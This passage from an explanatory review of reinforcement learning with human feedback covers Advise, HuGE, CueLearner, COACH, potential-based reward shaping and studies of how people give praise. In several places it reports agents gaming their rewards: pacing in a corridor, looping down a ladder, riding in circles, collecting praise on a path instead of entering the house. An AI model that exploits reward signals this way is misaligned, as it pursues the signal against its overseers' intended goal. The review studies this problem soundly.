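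Yu and colleagues repeat the 2015 explanation almost word for word, but add an example. The program seldom recommended moving towards the ghost, while people occasionally did so to reach the food sooner.

This explanation is hard to apply to their experiment because their software turned each recommendation into a bonus for one move and an equal penalty for the other three. A person who recommended going up therefore also penalized going right, just as the program did. People could recommend different routes in different games, but they could not approve two moves at once.

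The comparison was also less controlled than the one in 2015. People could slow the game down and choose when to step in, and the computer repeated their last piece of feedback until they gave new input. The two kinds of teacher therefore probably commented on different positions, and perhaps on different numbers of moves. The 50 runs came from only ten people. The experiment makes it less likely that the 2015 result was peculiar to one program or one group of volunteers, but it is weak evidence about what caused that result.

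Yu and colleagues also had people teach an agent to balance a pole on a cart. The people helped only slightly, which the researchers attributed to the strain of judging a constantly changing situation. In their simulations of the same task, a teacher that commented 1% of the time and was right 80% of the time helped a lot. They didn't compare the two directly, but people seem not to have had the advantage over a simulated teacher that they had in Pac-Man.

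### Advice about where to go

In another experiment, one person who commented on a tenth of the board did about as well as a program that commented on all of it. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Dagenais and David (2024) used a frozen-lake board of 144 squares, about a fifth of them holes. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. It earns 1 point for arriving and nothing otherwise, so its total over 10,000 games is the number of times it reached the goal.

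The teachers rated squares instead of moves, on a scale from −2 to +2, and gave all their advice before training began. A program gave the goal +2, each hole −2, and every other square between −1 and +1, depending on how many holes were next to it. Each person chose about 14 squares to rate.

The researchers then weakened the advice by attaching an uncertainty to it. At first the agent chooses each of the four moves 25% of the time. If a teacher gives a hole the lowest rating with no uncertainty, the probability of stepping into it drops to zero. With an uncertainty of 0.2 it drops to about 6%, and with 0.8 only to 21%, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

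*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) repeated the comparison on the same kind of lake. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal in each study, averaged over 30 runs.

| Uncertainty | Program, 2024 | Person, 2024 | Program, 2025 | Person, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 8,908 | 9,900 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 8,608 | 9,686 | 8,538 |
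| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,727 | 7,974 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,738 | 5,094 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 1,908 | 1,503 | 1,126 |

Without advice, the agent reached the goal 607 times in the first study and 698 times in the second.

In 2024 the person did better than the program at two of the five levels, which Dagenais and David attribute to human creativity. In 2025 the program did better at every level, and significantly better when the uncertainty was 0.4 or less. A second version of the program, which rated only the holes and the goal, did significantly better than the person only when the advice was completely certain.

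In 2025 the person giving advice was one of the two researchers, who knew the whole map, and the 2024 paper also describes the researchers trying out advice strategies themselves. This person was not a noisy teacher in the way the volunteers were. *Foundations for Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, an extended version of the second study, added a test with two advisers who each covered part of the map. David and Dagenais took both roles. The uncertainty made their advice weaker but not wrong.

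The program also wasn't an optimal critic of the agent's moves, because it knew which squares were dangerous but not which ones led to the goal. It gave the same +1 to a safe square in a useless corner as to a safe square on the best route. A person with the map could mark out a route with a few well-chosen ratings. We therefore learn more from these experiments about the value of choosing what to comment on than about the value of tolerating mistakes.

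### Good players and good teachers

The simulated teacher in the 2015 study played Pac-Man well, but it wasn't designed to teach. It didn't take into account what the learner already knew or how the learner would use a label. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) compared people with a program that does account for the learner. People tried to teach a policy to a Q-learning agent by giving it rewards. The optimal teaching program needed 11 steps, while people needed more and some never succeeded.

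People in that study did best with an agent that ignored future rewards (γ = 0) and changed its estimates drastically after each reward (α = 0.9). The researchers concluded that people expect a pupil to react immediately, and only to their latest feedback. The Pac-Man agent used very different settings (γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05), but with Advise each label directly affected the agent's choice of that move. This may have suited the volunteers, although nobody has tested whether it contributed to their success.

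*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the differences between simulated and human teachers as an open problem and calls for studies of what makes human feedback different. It also warns against generalising from small grids. Treating feedback as extra reward worked for all kinds of users in a simple grid but was ineffective in a version of Super Mario, even with expert teachers.

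More recent work has not settled how large the difference is. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated an agent's behaviour, and the results differed only slightly from those with simulated ratings. The people, unlike the simulation, often gave different ratings to behaviour that had earned similar rewards. Erskine and colleagues used only simulated teachers and left feedback from real people to future work.

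## Several optimal policies and the dangers of exploration

Cederborg and colleagues suggested that their volunteers taught Pac-Man better than the simulated teacher because people approve of more than one way to win. To see how this affects exploration, suppose an agent has four moves, and the first two are equally good. From experience, the agent gives each good move a probability of 0.4 and each bad move 0.1. A teacher then labels every move once. The table shows how Advise changes these probabilities at C = 0.7.

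| Move | No labels | Critic approves only the first | Teacher approves both good moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First good move | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Second good move | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| Each bad move | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

In this one state, the agent makes a bad move 20% of the time before it receives any labels. The critic that approves only one good move cuts this to 13%, and the teacher who approves both good moves cuts it to about 10%.

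The critic's narrower approval could be an advantage over a whole game. After five labels on each move, an agent taught by the critic picks the critic's favourite 98% of the time, while an agent taught by the other teacher still splits its choices evenly between the two good moves. Over six such choices in a row, the first agent follows the critic's route in about 88% of games. The second spreads its games over 64 equally good routes, taking each about 1.5% of the time.

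An agent learns about a square mainly by visiting it. If it keeps repeating a route, it learns that route quickly but learns little about the rest of the board, which matters if it ever ends up there.

### Critics that differ only in what they prefer

Sahni and colleagues tested this by replacing people with four kinds of program. None of them ever approved a bad move, but they favoured different optimal policies. Besides an all-policy critic and a single-policy critic, there were two new kinds:

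- The *single-path critic* knows one optimal route to the goal. It gives no feedback when the agent is anywhere else.
- The *adaptive critic* starts by approving every optimal action, then increasingly favours the ones the agent has chosen most often.

The adaptive critic approves an optimal action with probability exp(n − m), where n is how often the agent has taken that action in that state and m is the count for the optimal action it has taken most often there. If right and up are both optimal, and the agent has gone right five times and up three times, the critic always approves going right but approves going up only 14% of the time. The critic soon settles on whichever route the agent tried more.

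The critics gave feedback on about 30% of the agent's own moves as it learned. Unlike the simulated teacher in the Pac-Man study, the single-policy critic could therefore approve its preferred move whenever the agent tried it.

The learner also interpreted the labels a little differently. It assumed that a good move gets a "right" 70% of the time and a bad move 20%, while a good move gets a "wrong" 30% of the time and a bad move 60%. By Bayes' rule, each "right" multiplies the odds that a move is good by 3.5, and each "wrong" halves them. With one label per move, this gives the probabilities in the table above. But if the critic repeatedly labels a good move "wrong", the odds fall more slowly than in the Pac-Man study, where each "wrong" divided them by 2.3.

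### Grids with walls and pits

The agents had to cross a grid to a goal worth 10 points. In the simplest grid, walls left only two routes of equal length, and the agent had a real choice only in the starting corner. A second version had pits along one of the routes. An agent that fell into a pit lost 10 points, and the game ended.

The larger versions were ten squares by ten, and 57 of the squares had two optimal moves. An optimal policy can pick either move in each of these squares, so there are 2^57 optimal policies, or about 144 quadrillion. The all-policy critic only requires the optimal moves in each square, not a list of policies. To build the single-policy and single-path critics for these grids, Sahni and colleagues drew a policy or path at random from all the optimal ones, so their results depend less on one lucky or unlucky choice than the 2015 result did.

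A route past pits can be just as optimal as a safe one, because an agent that follows it perfectly never falls in, but it is worse for an agent that is still exploring. Suppose the agent moves at random one time in ten, and the route passes six squares where one of the four directions leads into a pit. The agent would fall in during about 14% of games. Each fall turns a gain of 10 points into a loss of 10, so the route would earn about 7 points on average, while the safe route would earn close to 10.

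Walls can have the opposite effect, because an agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is, while the same random move in the open might take it further from the goal. A route along a wall can therefore be quicker to learn than an equally short route through open space.

### When a narrower search was faster

On the small grid with pits, the agents learned fastest from critics that favoured the safe route. Even a critic that steered the agent towards the pits beat the all-policy critic. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the agent's reward was no longer significantly below the optimum by about episode 109 with the risky critic, compared with episode 177 with the all-policy critic.

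The all-policy critic approved both routes, so the agent kept trying both and had to learn each one, while the risky critic left it only one to learn. These episode numbers show when the agents reached the best reward, not how often they fell into a pit on the way. Someone whose robot breaks every time it falls might reasonably prefer the critic that teaches more slowly.

The results on the other grids depended on how costly mistakes were and where the agent started.

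| Grid | Result |
|---|---|
| Small, walls only | All critics about equal |
| Small, with pits | Safe-route critics fastest; risky-route critic ahead of the all-policy critic |
| Large, walls only | All-policy critic slightly ahead; single-path critic slowest |
| Large, with pits | Safe-policy critic ahead of safe-path critic; both ahead of the all-policy and adaptive critics |
| Large, with pits, random starting squares | All-policy and adaptive critics best |
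| Large, walls only, 10% of moves replaced by random ones | Order much the same; single-path critic slower still |

On the large grids, the single-path critic gave the agent little feedback when it most needed it, because an agent that has just begun to explore rarely stays on one particular route out of so many. The all-policy critic's lead on the large grid with walls was so small that the published graph includes a magnified inset to show it.

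Random starting squares made a bigger difference. An agent that may start anywhere has to know the whole board, including the dangerous parts, so a critic that keeps it on one route leaves it unprepared. Agents trained by the risky-policy critic did worse at first than those trained by the safe-policy critic, but overtook them at around episode 15. They had died often early on, and had learned to get past the pits.

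### What people do about the risky route

None of these critics matches everyone's behaviour. A companion study, *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016), investigated which optimal policies people favour on two grids. On the grid where exploration was risky, 60% of participants preferred to discourage the agent from exploring the dangerous part, and the other 40% said they had no preference.

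The majority were therefore closest to the safe-route critics, which had taught fastest on the grids with pits. This may be another reason the volunteers succeeded in Pac-Man. Sahni and colleagues point out that the volunteers may have steered the agent towards winning strategies that were easier to learn, whether or not they approved the others. A critic built with Q-learning wouldn't necessarily do this. Its Q-values are calculated as if the agent will act optimally after each move, so they don't include the danger of a random step next to a ghost.

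### How well this fits the Pac-Man result

The grid results only partly support the 2015 explanation. Approving every optimal move helped slightly when mistakes had minor consequences, and clearly helped when the agent could start anywhere. When exploring was dangerous and the agent always started in the same place, it learned faster from a critic that approved only one policy, even a risky one.

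Pac-Man has features of both situations. The agent loses 500 points if the ghost catches it, which makes exploration dangerous, as in the grids with pits. But the ghost also turns at random, so the agent keeps ending up in new positions, much as it does with random starting squares. We can't tell from the grid results which feature matters more.

Cederborg and colleagues left out the points their Pac-Man agent lost while exploring, whereas the grid study counted falls into pits against its agents. The Pac-Man critic could comment only on recorded moves, which may have made its rejections of good moves more harmful than such rejections were on the grids.

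Sahni and colleagues also didn't add any mistakes to the labels. Their experiments show that the choice of which optimal policies to approve affects learning, but they don't show how many mistakes a teacher who approves several optimal policies could make before a flawless critic who approves only one would teach better. Sahni and colleagues add that it isn't clear how the results carry over to tasks with continuous states, where the learner also has to generalise from one state to another.

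### Letting people guide the search and nothing else

On all these grids, the agent still got its rewards from the goal and the pits, whatever the critic approved. A poor critic could waste the agent's time, but the rewards would still correct the agent. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) built a method around this separation in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*. They observe that a reward function normally both defines what the agent should achieve and guides its exploration. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses people only to guide exploration.

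HuGE needs a goal that someone can describe as a state, such as a kitchen with three particular doors open. Training then repeats these steps:

1. People look at pairs of states the robot has already reached and choose the one closer to the goal.
2. A neural network uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these choices into an estimated distance from each state to the goal.
3. The robot picks a state it has visited before, usually one that seems close to the goal, and goes back there. This is the "breadcrumb".
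4. From there it moves at random for a while and records any new states it reaches.
5. It learns from everything it has recorded by treating each attempt as a correct example of how to reach the states it actually reached.

The last step, called hindsight relabelling, doesn't use the human labels. If the robot tries to open the microwave but opens a cabinet instead, the recording becomes an example of how to open the cabinet. A wrong human label may send the robot to the wrong part of the kitchen, but it doesn't corrupt what the robot learns about getting there.

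In the third step, the robot picks a state with probability proportional to exp(−α × estimated distance). Suppose three states have estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. At α = 1, the robot picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. At α = 3 it picks the nearest one 95% of the time, and at α = 0 it picks all three equally often. A lower α therefore protects the robot against bad labels but slows the search when the labels are good.

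### 109 volunteers and a simulated kitchen

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE with 109 volunteers in 13 countries, recruited through collaborators' acquaintances. A simulated robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The volunteers looked at pairs of pictures on a phone or computer and clicked on the one that showed the arm closer to finishing the task, or on "I don't know". The researchers suggested that each volunteer make 30 comparisons, which took about two minutes, and collected 2,678 labels in total.

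The robot did better with the crowd's labels than with labels from a program or with 1,670 labels from four people. Having many teachers therefore doesn't seem to have hurt, although the crowd gave about 1,000 more labels than the four people did.

The program judged progress by summing the arm's distance from the next door and how far that door still had to move, with a bonus for every stage already completed. It applied this formula without error, but the formula ignored everything else, such as whether the arm was at a useful angle to pull the door. Torne and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' labels contained information that the formula left out. The experiment therefore shows people beating a rough measure of progress, but it doesn't show that they can beat a critic that knows the true number of steps to the goal.

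In simulation, Torne and colleagues also tried a guide that used exact distances to pick the best state to explore from. The table below gives the average distance left to the goal with this guide, with HuGE, and with a reward model that the agent maximised directly. Programs generated all the labels. Lower is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | HuGE | Exact guide | Reward model |
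|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 0.4 | 18.5 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 1.06 | 3.43 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 0.1 | 6.5 |
| Building a castle from blocks | 0.36 | 1.00 | 12.54 |

Each figure averages only four runs, and most of the differences between HuGE and the exact guide are too small to be very meaningful. Once the search was heading in roughly the right direction, more precise guidance helped little.

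The reward model did much worse, but we can't attribute the whole gap to how it used the feedback, because its agent also used a different learning algorithm. When Torne and colleagues gave that algorithm the program's formula as a reward, with no learned model in between, it solved the maze but did just as badly at stacking and castle-building, so errors in a reward model can't explain those failures.

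### How far label errors can do harm

To test the effect of bad labels, Torne and colleagues added random noise to the distances that the program compared. The agent had to cross four rooms to reach a goal about 1.6 units from the start. It took longer with more noise, but it still learned to reach the goal.

One of their examples used a noise level of 1. If that means noise with a standard deviation of 1 was added separately to each distance, the program would choose wrongly about 36% of the time between states one room apart, and about 13% of the time between the start and the goal. These errors are like those of a Bradley–Terry teacher, which errs mostly on close calls.

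With this much noise, the network's map showed three promising places, only one of which was the goal. An agent that used the map as its reward could settle at either of the other two. HuGE sent the agent to all three, and hindsight relabelling taught it how to reach each one, so it could go to the goal when someone later asked it to.

The agent also succeeded, though more slowly, when the program answered only if one state was at least a room closer than the other, and when the labels stopped after the agent had reached the second room. Five labels at a time worked about as well as twenty or a hundred, but one at a time was too few.

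Torne and colleagues argue that wrong or missing labels can only slow the search, and that the policy still converges to an optimal one. Their argument relies on the robot continuing to visit every promising state occasionally. Random errors make the search less direct, but a systematic error could make it too slow to be practical, even if the robot might eventually reach the goal. If people consistently judged a dead end to be 5 units closer to the goal than the state that really leads there, the robot would explore from the dead end about 150 times as often at α = 1, and more than three million times as often at α = 3.

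"Optimal" also has a limited meaning here. HuGE measures success by whether the robot ends up at the goal, so a clumsy route counts as much as an elegant one. The people giving feedback don't choose the goal, and if someone specifies the wrong one, good labels will only help the robot reach it sooner.

The method has also worked on a real robot, which learned to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere using five initial demonstrations and about 130 comparisons from one person. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) describes a later system that used comparisons from crowd workers to guide robots that nobody returns to a starting position between attempts. Such a robot can't easily get back to a distant state, so the system also takes into account which states the robot can currently reach.

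### A teacher no better than a coin toss

Guidance can also be harmless because the learner can ignore it. In *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (2017), Lin, Harrison and colleagues trained an agent to find an object in a copy of Minecraft. The agent asked a simulated teacher about every possible action, because several might be acceptable, and took one of the approved actions at random. But the teacher had only one best action for each position, so the experiment did not test the value of approving several.

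The agent decided when to ask for advice based on its neural network's error in predicting rewards. It always took advice when the error was at its highest, and only about 30% of the time once the error had fallen to a hundredth of that. It also made some moves at random, using neither the network nor the teacher.

An accurate teacher helped the agent learn faster on a difficult map, but on an easy map the agent did just as well without one. When Lin and colleagues reduced the teacher's accuracy to 50%, the agent did about as well as one with no teacher. They also tried a check that made the agent rely less on a teacher who often disagreed with the agent's network. The check slightly slowed learning from a perfect teacher and did not clearly help with poor ones.

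Other designs tolerate unreliable teachers less well. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) let agents choose between several simulated teachers in navigation tasks. Learning failed badly when the teachers' accuracy or availability fell below 60%. When random advice does not harm an agent's learning, the reason is how the agent combines that advice with its own experience.

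### "More to the left"

A critique tells the agent that it did something wrong, but not what would have been better. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) uses directions instead, such as "more to the left". A neural network learns from these directions to predict corrections, then adjusts the agent's actions in every second episode. It stops after a set number of episodes, and the agent continues alone. The agent's learning method can use actions the agent didn't choose, so the agent also learns from the corrected ones.

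The researchers tested this on simulated billiards and on a four-legged robot that had to walk to a goal without hitting anything. The table shows roughly how many labels each kind of feedback needed for a similar benefit.

| Task | Directions | Right-or-wrong labels | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billiards | 500–1,000 | About five times as many | About as many |
| Walking to a goal | 350–500 | About ten times as many | 50–100 |

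In billiards, this guidance cut training by about a third. The walking robot learned almost nothing without help, because it earned no reward until it reached the goal. Demonstrations were especially efficient for the robot, probably because heading straight for the goal usually works and is easy to copy.

Billiards often offers several good shots, which could explain why demonstrations lost their advantage. Suppose good shots lie at 20° and 80°. A network that learns from demonstrations of both might aim halfway between them, at 50°, and miss. Schiavi and colleagues define a correction as pointing from the agent's current aim towards a better action. A teacher could tell an agent aiming at 30° to go lower and one aiming at 70° to go higher, without having to decide which shot is best.

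Programs supplied the labels for these comparisons, with no errors deliberately added, so the results provide little evidence about tolerance to noise. In the one test with human labels, the researchers gave 500 directions themselves in under 40 minutes. The robot they trained with these labels then crossed real obstacle courses with only minor scrapes.

In another of their tests, feedback also controlled the finished behaviour. They put an already trained robot in a very different building and let a correction network adjust its movements permanently. Without corrections, the robot reached the goal 68% of the time and collided 4% of the time. When the network could turn it in any direction, its success rate fell to 61% and its collision rate rose to 21%. A route planner with the same freedom to correct the robot raised its success rate to 93%, so the fault lay in what the network had learned.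 During training, the agent could have learned from its rewards that such corrections were bad, but here nothing overruled them.

### When guidance lasts too long

A teacher who helps a beginner can hold back a more capable agent, even if the teacher's advice hasn't got any worse. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) studied agents that store advice and reuse it in similar situations. A simulated teacher gave advice half the time. When the agent had no new advice, it could look up similar situations and take a majority vote or an average of the actions stored for them.

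The new method solves a problem that Advise has with continuous states. A simulated four-legged robot never reused advice when it could do so only in exactly the same state. With the new method, it reused advice more than 100,000 times and learned faster early on. In some tasks, however, the stored advice later reduced the agent's rewards. Looser matching between states gave the agent more advice to reuse and better results at first, but eventually prevented it from settling on a good policy.

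Reusing advice also makes the teacher's mistakes more harmful. Even when the teacher was right 90% of the time, its errors noticeably affected learning. A random mistake would normally affect one move, but once the advice is stored, the agent can repeat the mistake whenever it reaches a similar situation.

One solution is to end the guidance after a fixed number of steps. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025), a model trained on images and text suggests actions to the agent until that limit is reached. The agent also ignores any suggestion that matches the action it already rates highest. Otherwise, the advice would make it too confident in that action and it would stop exploring too soon, like the agent above that took the critic's preferred move 98% of the time.

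Another approach is to treat advice as a range. In *ReF-HIL* (2026), a robot learns from demonstrations and corrections which actions are close to what a person would do. It can then choose whichever of these earns the most reward, with no penalty for departing from the person's exact action. The robot can therefore outperform its teacher, provided that the better actions aren't too far from the human ones.

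*Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that carry out tasks in several turns. During training, the model receives written feedback on its work and learns to act more as it would have if it had seen that feedback beforehand. But seeing feedback can change a model's behaviour for irrelevant reasons, so this training might push even an optimal policy away from the best actions. The method therefore guides the model only on turns that fail some requirement. Once the model meets all the requirements, it learns from the task's reward alone.

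All these methods limit how long or how strongly the advice affects the agent's choices. Advice that changes the agent's Q-values is harder to limit. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game in which researchers raised the Q-value of going up whenever the agent was on a ladder, expecting it to learn faster. Instead, the agent got stuck in a loop, climbing down the ladder so that it could go up again.

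## What goes wrong when praise is treated as reward

An agent that treats a teacher's praise as reward can end up undoing its progress to earn the praise again, just as the agent on the ladder kept climbing down so that it could go back up.

Suppose a teacher wants an agent in a corridor to leave through the door at one end. The teacher gives +1 for each step towards the door, including the step through it, and −0.5 for each step back. A person would soon see what the teacher wanted. But an agent that steps back and then forward gains half a point and returns to where it started. It can repeat this forever, whereas the praise stops if it leaves.

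Discounting makes pacing less attractive, but γ = 0.9 is not low enough to stop it. One step from the door, the agent can leave and collect a reward of 1, but pacing forever is worth 2.1. The agent would leave only if γ were below about 0.82. A larger reward at the door would also make it leave, but at γ = 0.99 that reward would have to be more than 24.6.

### Which rewards are safe to add

Programmers have caused this problem too. In the 1990s, a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for progress towards its goal learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid such mistakes. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its "potential". Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add to the task's own reward

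F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the potentials are, any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them. If extra rewards can't be written in this form, there is some task in which every policy that is optimal with them is suboptimal without them, though they may be harmless in other tasks.

The theorem holds because the potentials cancel. Without discounting, three moves add (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂), which is Φ₃ − Φ₀. With discounting, T moves add γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If every state that ends the task has a potential of zero, a finished task adds −Φ(first state) whichever route the agent took. Adding the same amount to every policy's total can't change which one is best.

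The praise in the corridor breaks the condition. Without discounting, the +1 for a step forward requires the nearer square's potential to be 1 higher than the farther square's, but the −0.5 for the step back requires it to be only 0.5 higher. With γ = 0.9, potentials of −2.1 for the last square and −2.9 for the one before it would fit the moves between them, but the +1 for leaving requires the last square to have a potential of −1.

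A teacher could fix this by setting each square's potential to the negative of its distance from the door. With γ = 0.9, a step forward to the last square earns 1.1 and the step back loses 0.8. The agent still gains a little on each round trip, but the discounted rewards from pacing forever add up to exactly 1, the same as leaving at once. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the theorem allows positive rewards around a loop but rules out an overall gain from looping.

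If a teacher's feedback followed the theorem perfectly and were the agent's only reward, every policy would earn the same total. The agent would need the task's own reward to have a reason to prefer one policy over another.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning by any amount. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task with lava, where the potential depends on the straight-line distance to the goal. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns at most 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5, because death ends the game and returns the potential to zero. Over a whole game, the extra rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, but an inexperienced agent gets its biggest immediate bonus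 for dying.

Few people would think of their advice as differences in potential. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes how Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to convert any reward into this form automatically. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion could still change the optimal policy. They proposed shrinking the extra reward to zero during training.

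### Do people use praise as payment?

Teachers who thought of praise as reward would try not to create loops. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people avoid them by asking participants to train virtual dogs. Each dog started in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three board and had to reach a house in the top right. It had to follow a path up the left side and along the top, and stay out of the garden that filled the other four squares.

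In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves, covering every possible move on the board. Their scale ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, no response and praise to a few treats (+1). They also said which mixtures of scolding and praise they thought a dog would prefer to no response.

Judging by those answers, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one loop that would earn a dog a net reward. One loop went up the path, down through the garden and back to the start. The dog earned an average of +1.20 each time round, because praise for the four good steps outweighed punishment for the two bad ones.

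People gave feedback in two main ways. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step along the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could earn praise by walking back and forth. An earlier analysis of the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), found only one person whose feedback would have suited a dog that maximised reward.

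The wording of the scale didn't explain this. Ho and colleagues gave 40 more people a scale with only physical rewards and punishments, and another 40 a scale with only praise and scolding. In the first group, 36 of the 40 people gave feedback that contained loops, as did 35 of the 40 in the second.

With practice, people gave the loop less reward. In one experiment, 37 people trained a single dog that improved over several days whatever they did and then walked the six-step loop, which earned +0.67. When 41 other people first saw seven days of perfect behaviour, the loop earned only +0.19, which could be chance. They still praised the correct steps along the path, though less than before, so shorter loops may still have earned positive reward.

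### Dogs that learned from the feedback

In the final three experiments, 540 people trained virtual animals or children that actually learned. Ho and colleagues used six learning programs. Four were designed to maximise the teacher's rewards, while the other two treated each reward or punishment as evidence about which moves the teacher wanted, much as Advise does. Training lasted ten game days of up to ten steps each.

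People taught all six programs to stay on the path, but only the two that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. The others collected praise on the path instead. In the first of these experiments, programs that could plan ahead did worse than those that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding the loops that earned praise. People didn't cut their praise in response, and gave the planners slightly more. The main result was the same when the programs made no random moves, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to keep off a white carpet.

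These dogs had no other rewards and no penalty for walking. In the small grid from the first section, where every move subtracts a point, a six-step loop that earned 1.20 in praise would lose 4.8 points overall. Pac-Man also loses a point for each step. Praise loops are therefore most dangerous when feedback replaces the task's reward or is large compared with it.

People also seem to treat punishment as a message when they think about its effects. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one.

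### The same move can earn praise or blame

An agent that treats labels as judgments of its moves avoids the loops, but it may wrongly assume that a move will always get the same label. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares.

Every participant watched the dog make three trips. On the first two, the dog crossed the forbidden squares, took a safe but slow detour, or took the shortest safe route, depending on the participant's group. On the third, it always took the slow detour. The researchers compared the feedback each group gave for the first step of the third trip, on a scale from −50 to +50.

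| First two trips | Average feedback on the detour |
|---|---|
| Crossed forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Took the same detour | −18.3 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it otherwise. Tiredness could explain why teachers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on, but it can't explain why one group here praised the same step that the others criticised at the same point in training.

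However, the feedback didn't purely measure improvement. If it had, the dog that repeated its detour would have scored about zero, and the dog that got worse would have scored lowest. Perhaps people were impatient with a dog that wasn't improving, although the difference between those two groups could be due to chance.

A learner that adds up labels, as Advise does, can lose information when the teacher's standards rise. If the teacher praises a detour five times while it is an improvement, then criticises it five times once the agent can do better, the labels cancel out and the agent treats the detour as if nobody had commented on it. This was probably less of a problem in the 2015 Pac-Man study, because the volunteers judged recorded games and never saw the agent improve.

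### COACH: feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that changes in this way. It treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the total if it follows that policy from s onward. The earlier Q-values were for an agent that acts optimally after action a.

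Suppose the agent in the small grid picks its first move at random and then takes the shortest route. From the first square, it can expect 5 points. Going up or right is worth 6, an advantage of +1, and bumping into the edge is worth 4, an advantage of −1. Once the agent always goes up, it expects 6 points, so going up has an advantage of zero. A teacher whose feedback matches the advantage therefore stops praising a move once the agent has mastered it. Going right, which starts the other shortest route, also has an advantage of zero, so this teacher doesn't punish it, although a single-policy critic would.

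An action's advantage can also change sign. If a forbidden shortcut is worth 2 points, a detour 5 and the best route 6, the detour has an advantage of +3 for a dog that always takes the shortcut, but −1 for one that always takes the best route.

COACH changes the policy directly, without first learning a reward function. After feedback f on action a, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

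Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises it fastest. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence (f = 0) changes nothing. Dividing by π(s, a) makes up for the fact that the agent gets more feedback on the actions it takes more often.

If the feedback equals the advantage on average, these changes lead to a policy that no small adjustment can improve. Random errors needn't prevent this. If a teacher reverses 30% of the signals at random, the average is still 40% of the true advantage, so the agent learns more slowly but in the same direction. However, a teacher can only guess the agent's current policy by watching the agent.

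People take time to react, so COACH applies feedback to an action from a moment earlier. MacGlashan and colleagues used a delay of 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which describes Deep COACH, used just over a second. COACH can also keep a fading record of recent actions, called an eligibility trace, so that feedback affects several of them.

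### Three flawless critics and three algorithms

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and an earlier method, TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal without entering a row of forbidden squares. Programs gave three kinds of feedback, none with any random errors:

- *task feedback* was +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square and 0 otherwise;
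- *action feedback* was the same, but with +1 for each step that matched an optimal policy;
- *improvement feedback* was the action's advantage under the agent's current policy.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Best | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable with one, but slower than Q-learning |
| Action | Failed, because it looped to avoid finishing | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
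| Improvement | Poor for most of training; 14% of runs still bad after 100 games | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Q-learning performed best with task feedback but failed when the critic also praised correct steps. The praise contained useful information, and TAMER and COACH learned well from it. Each result summarises 99 runs.

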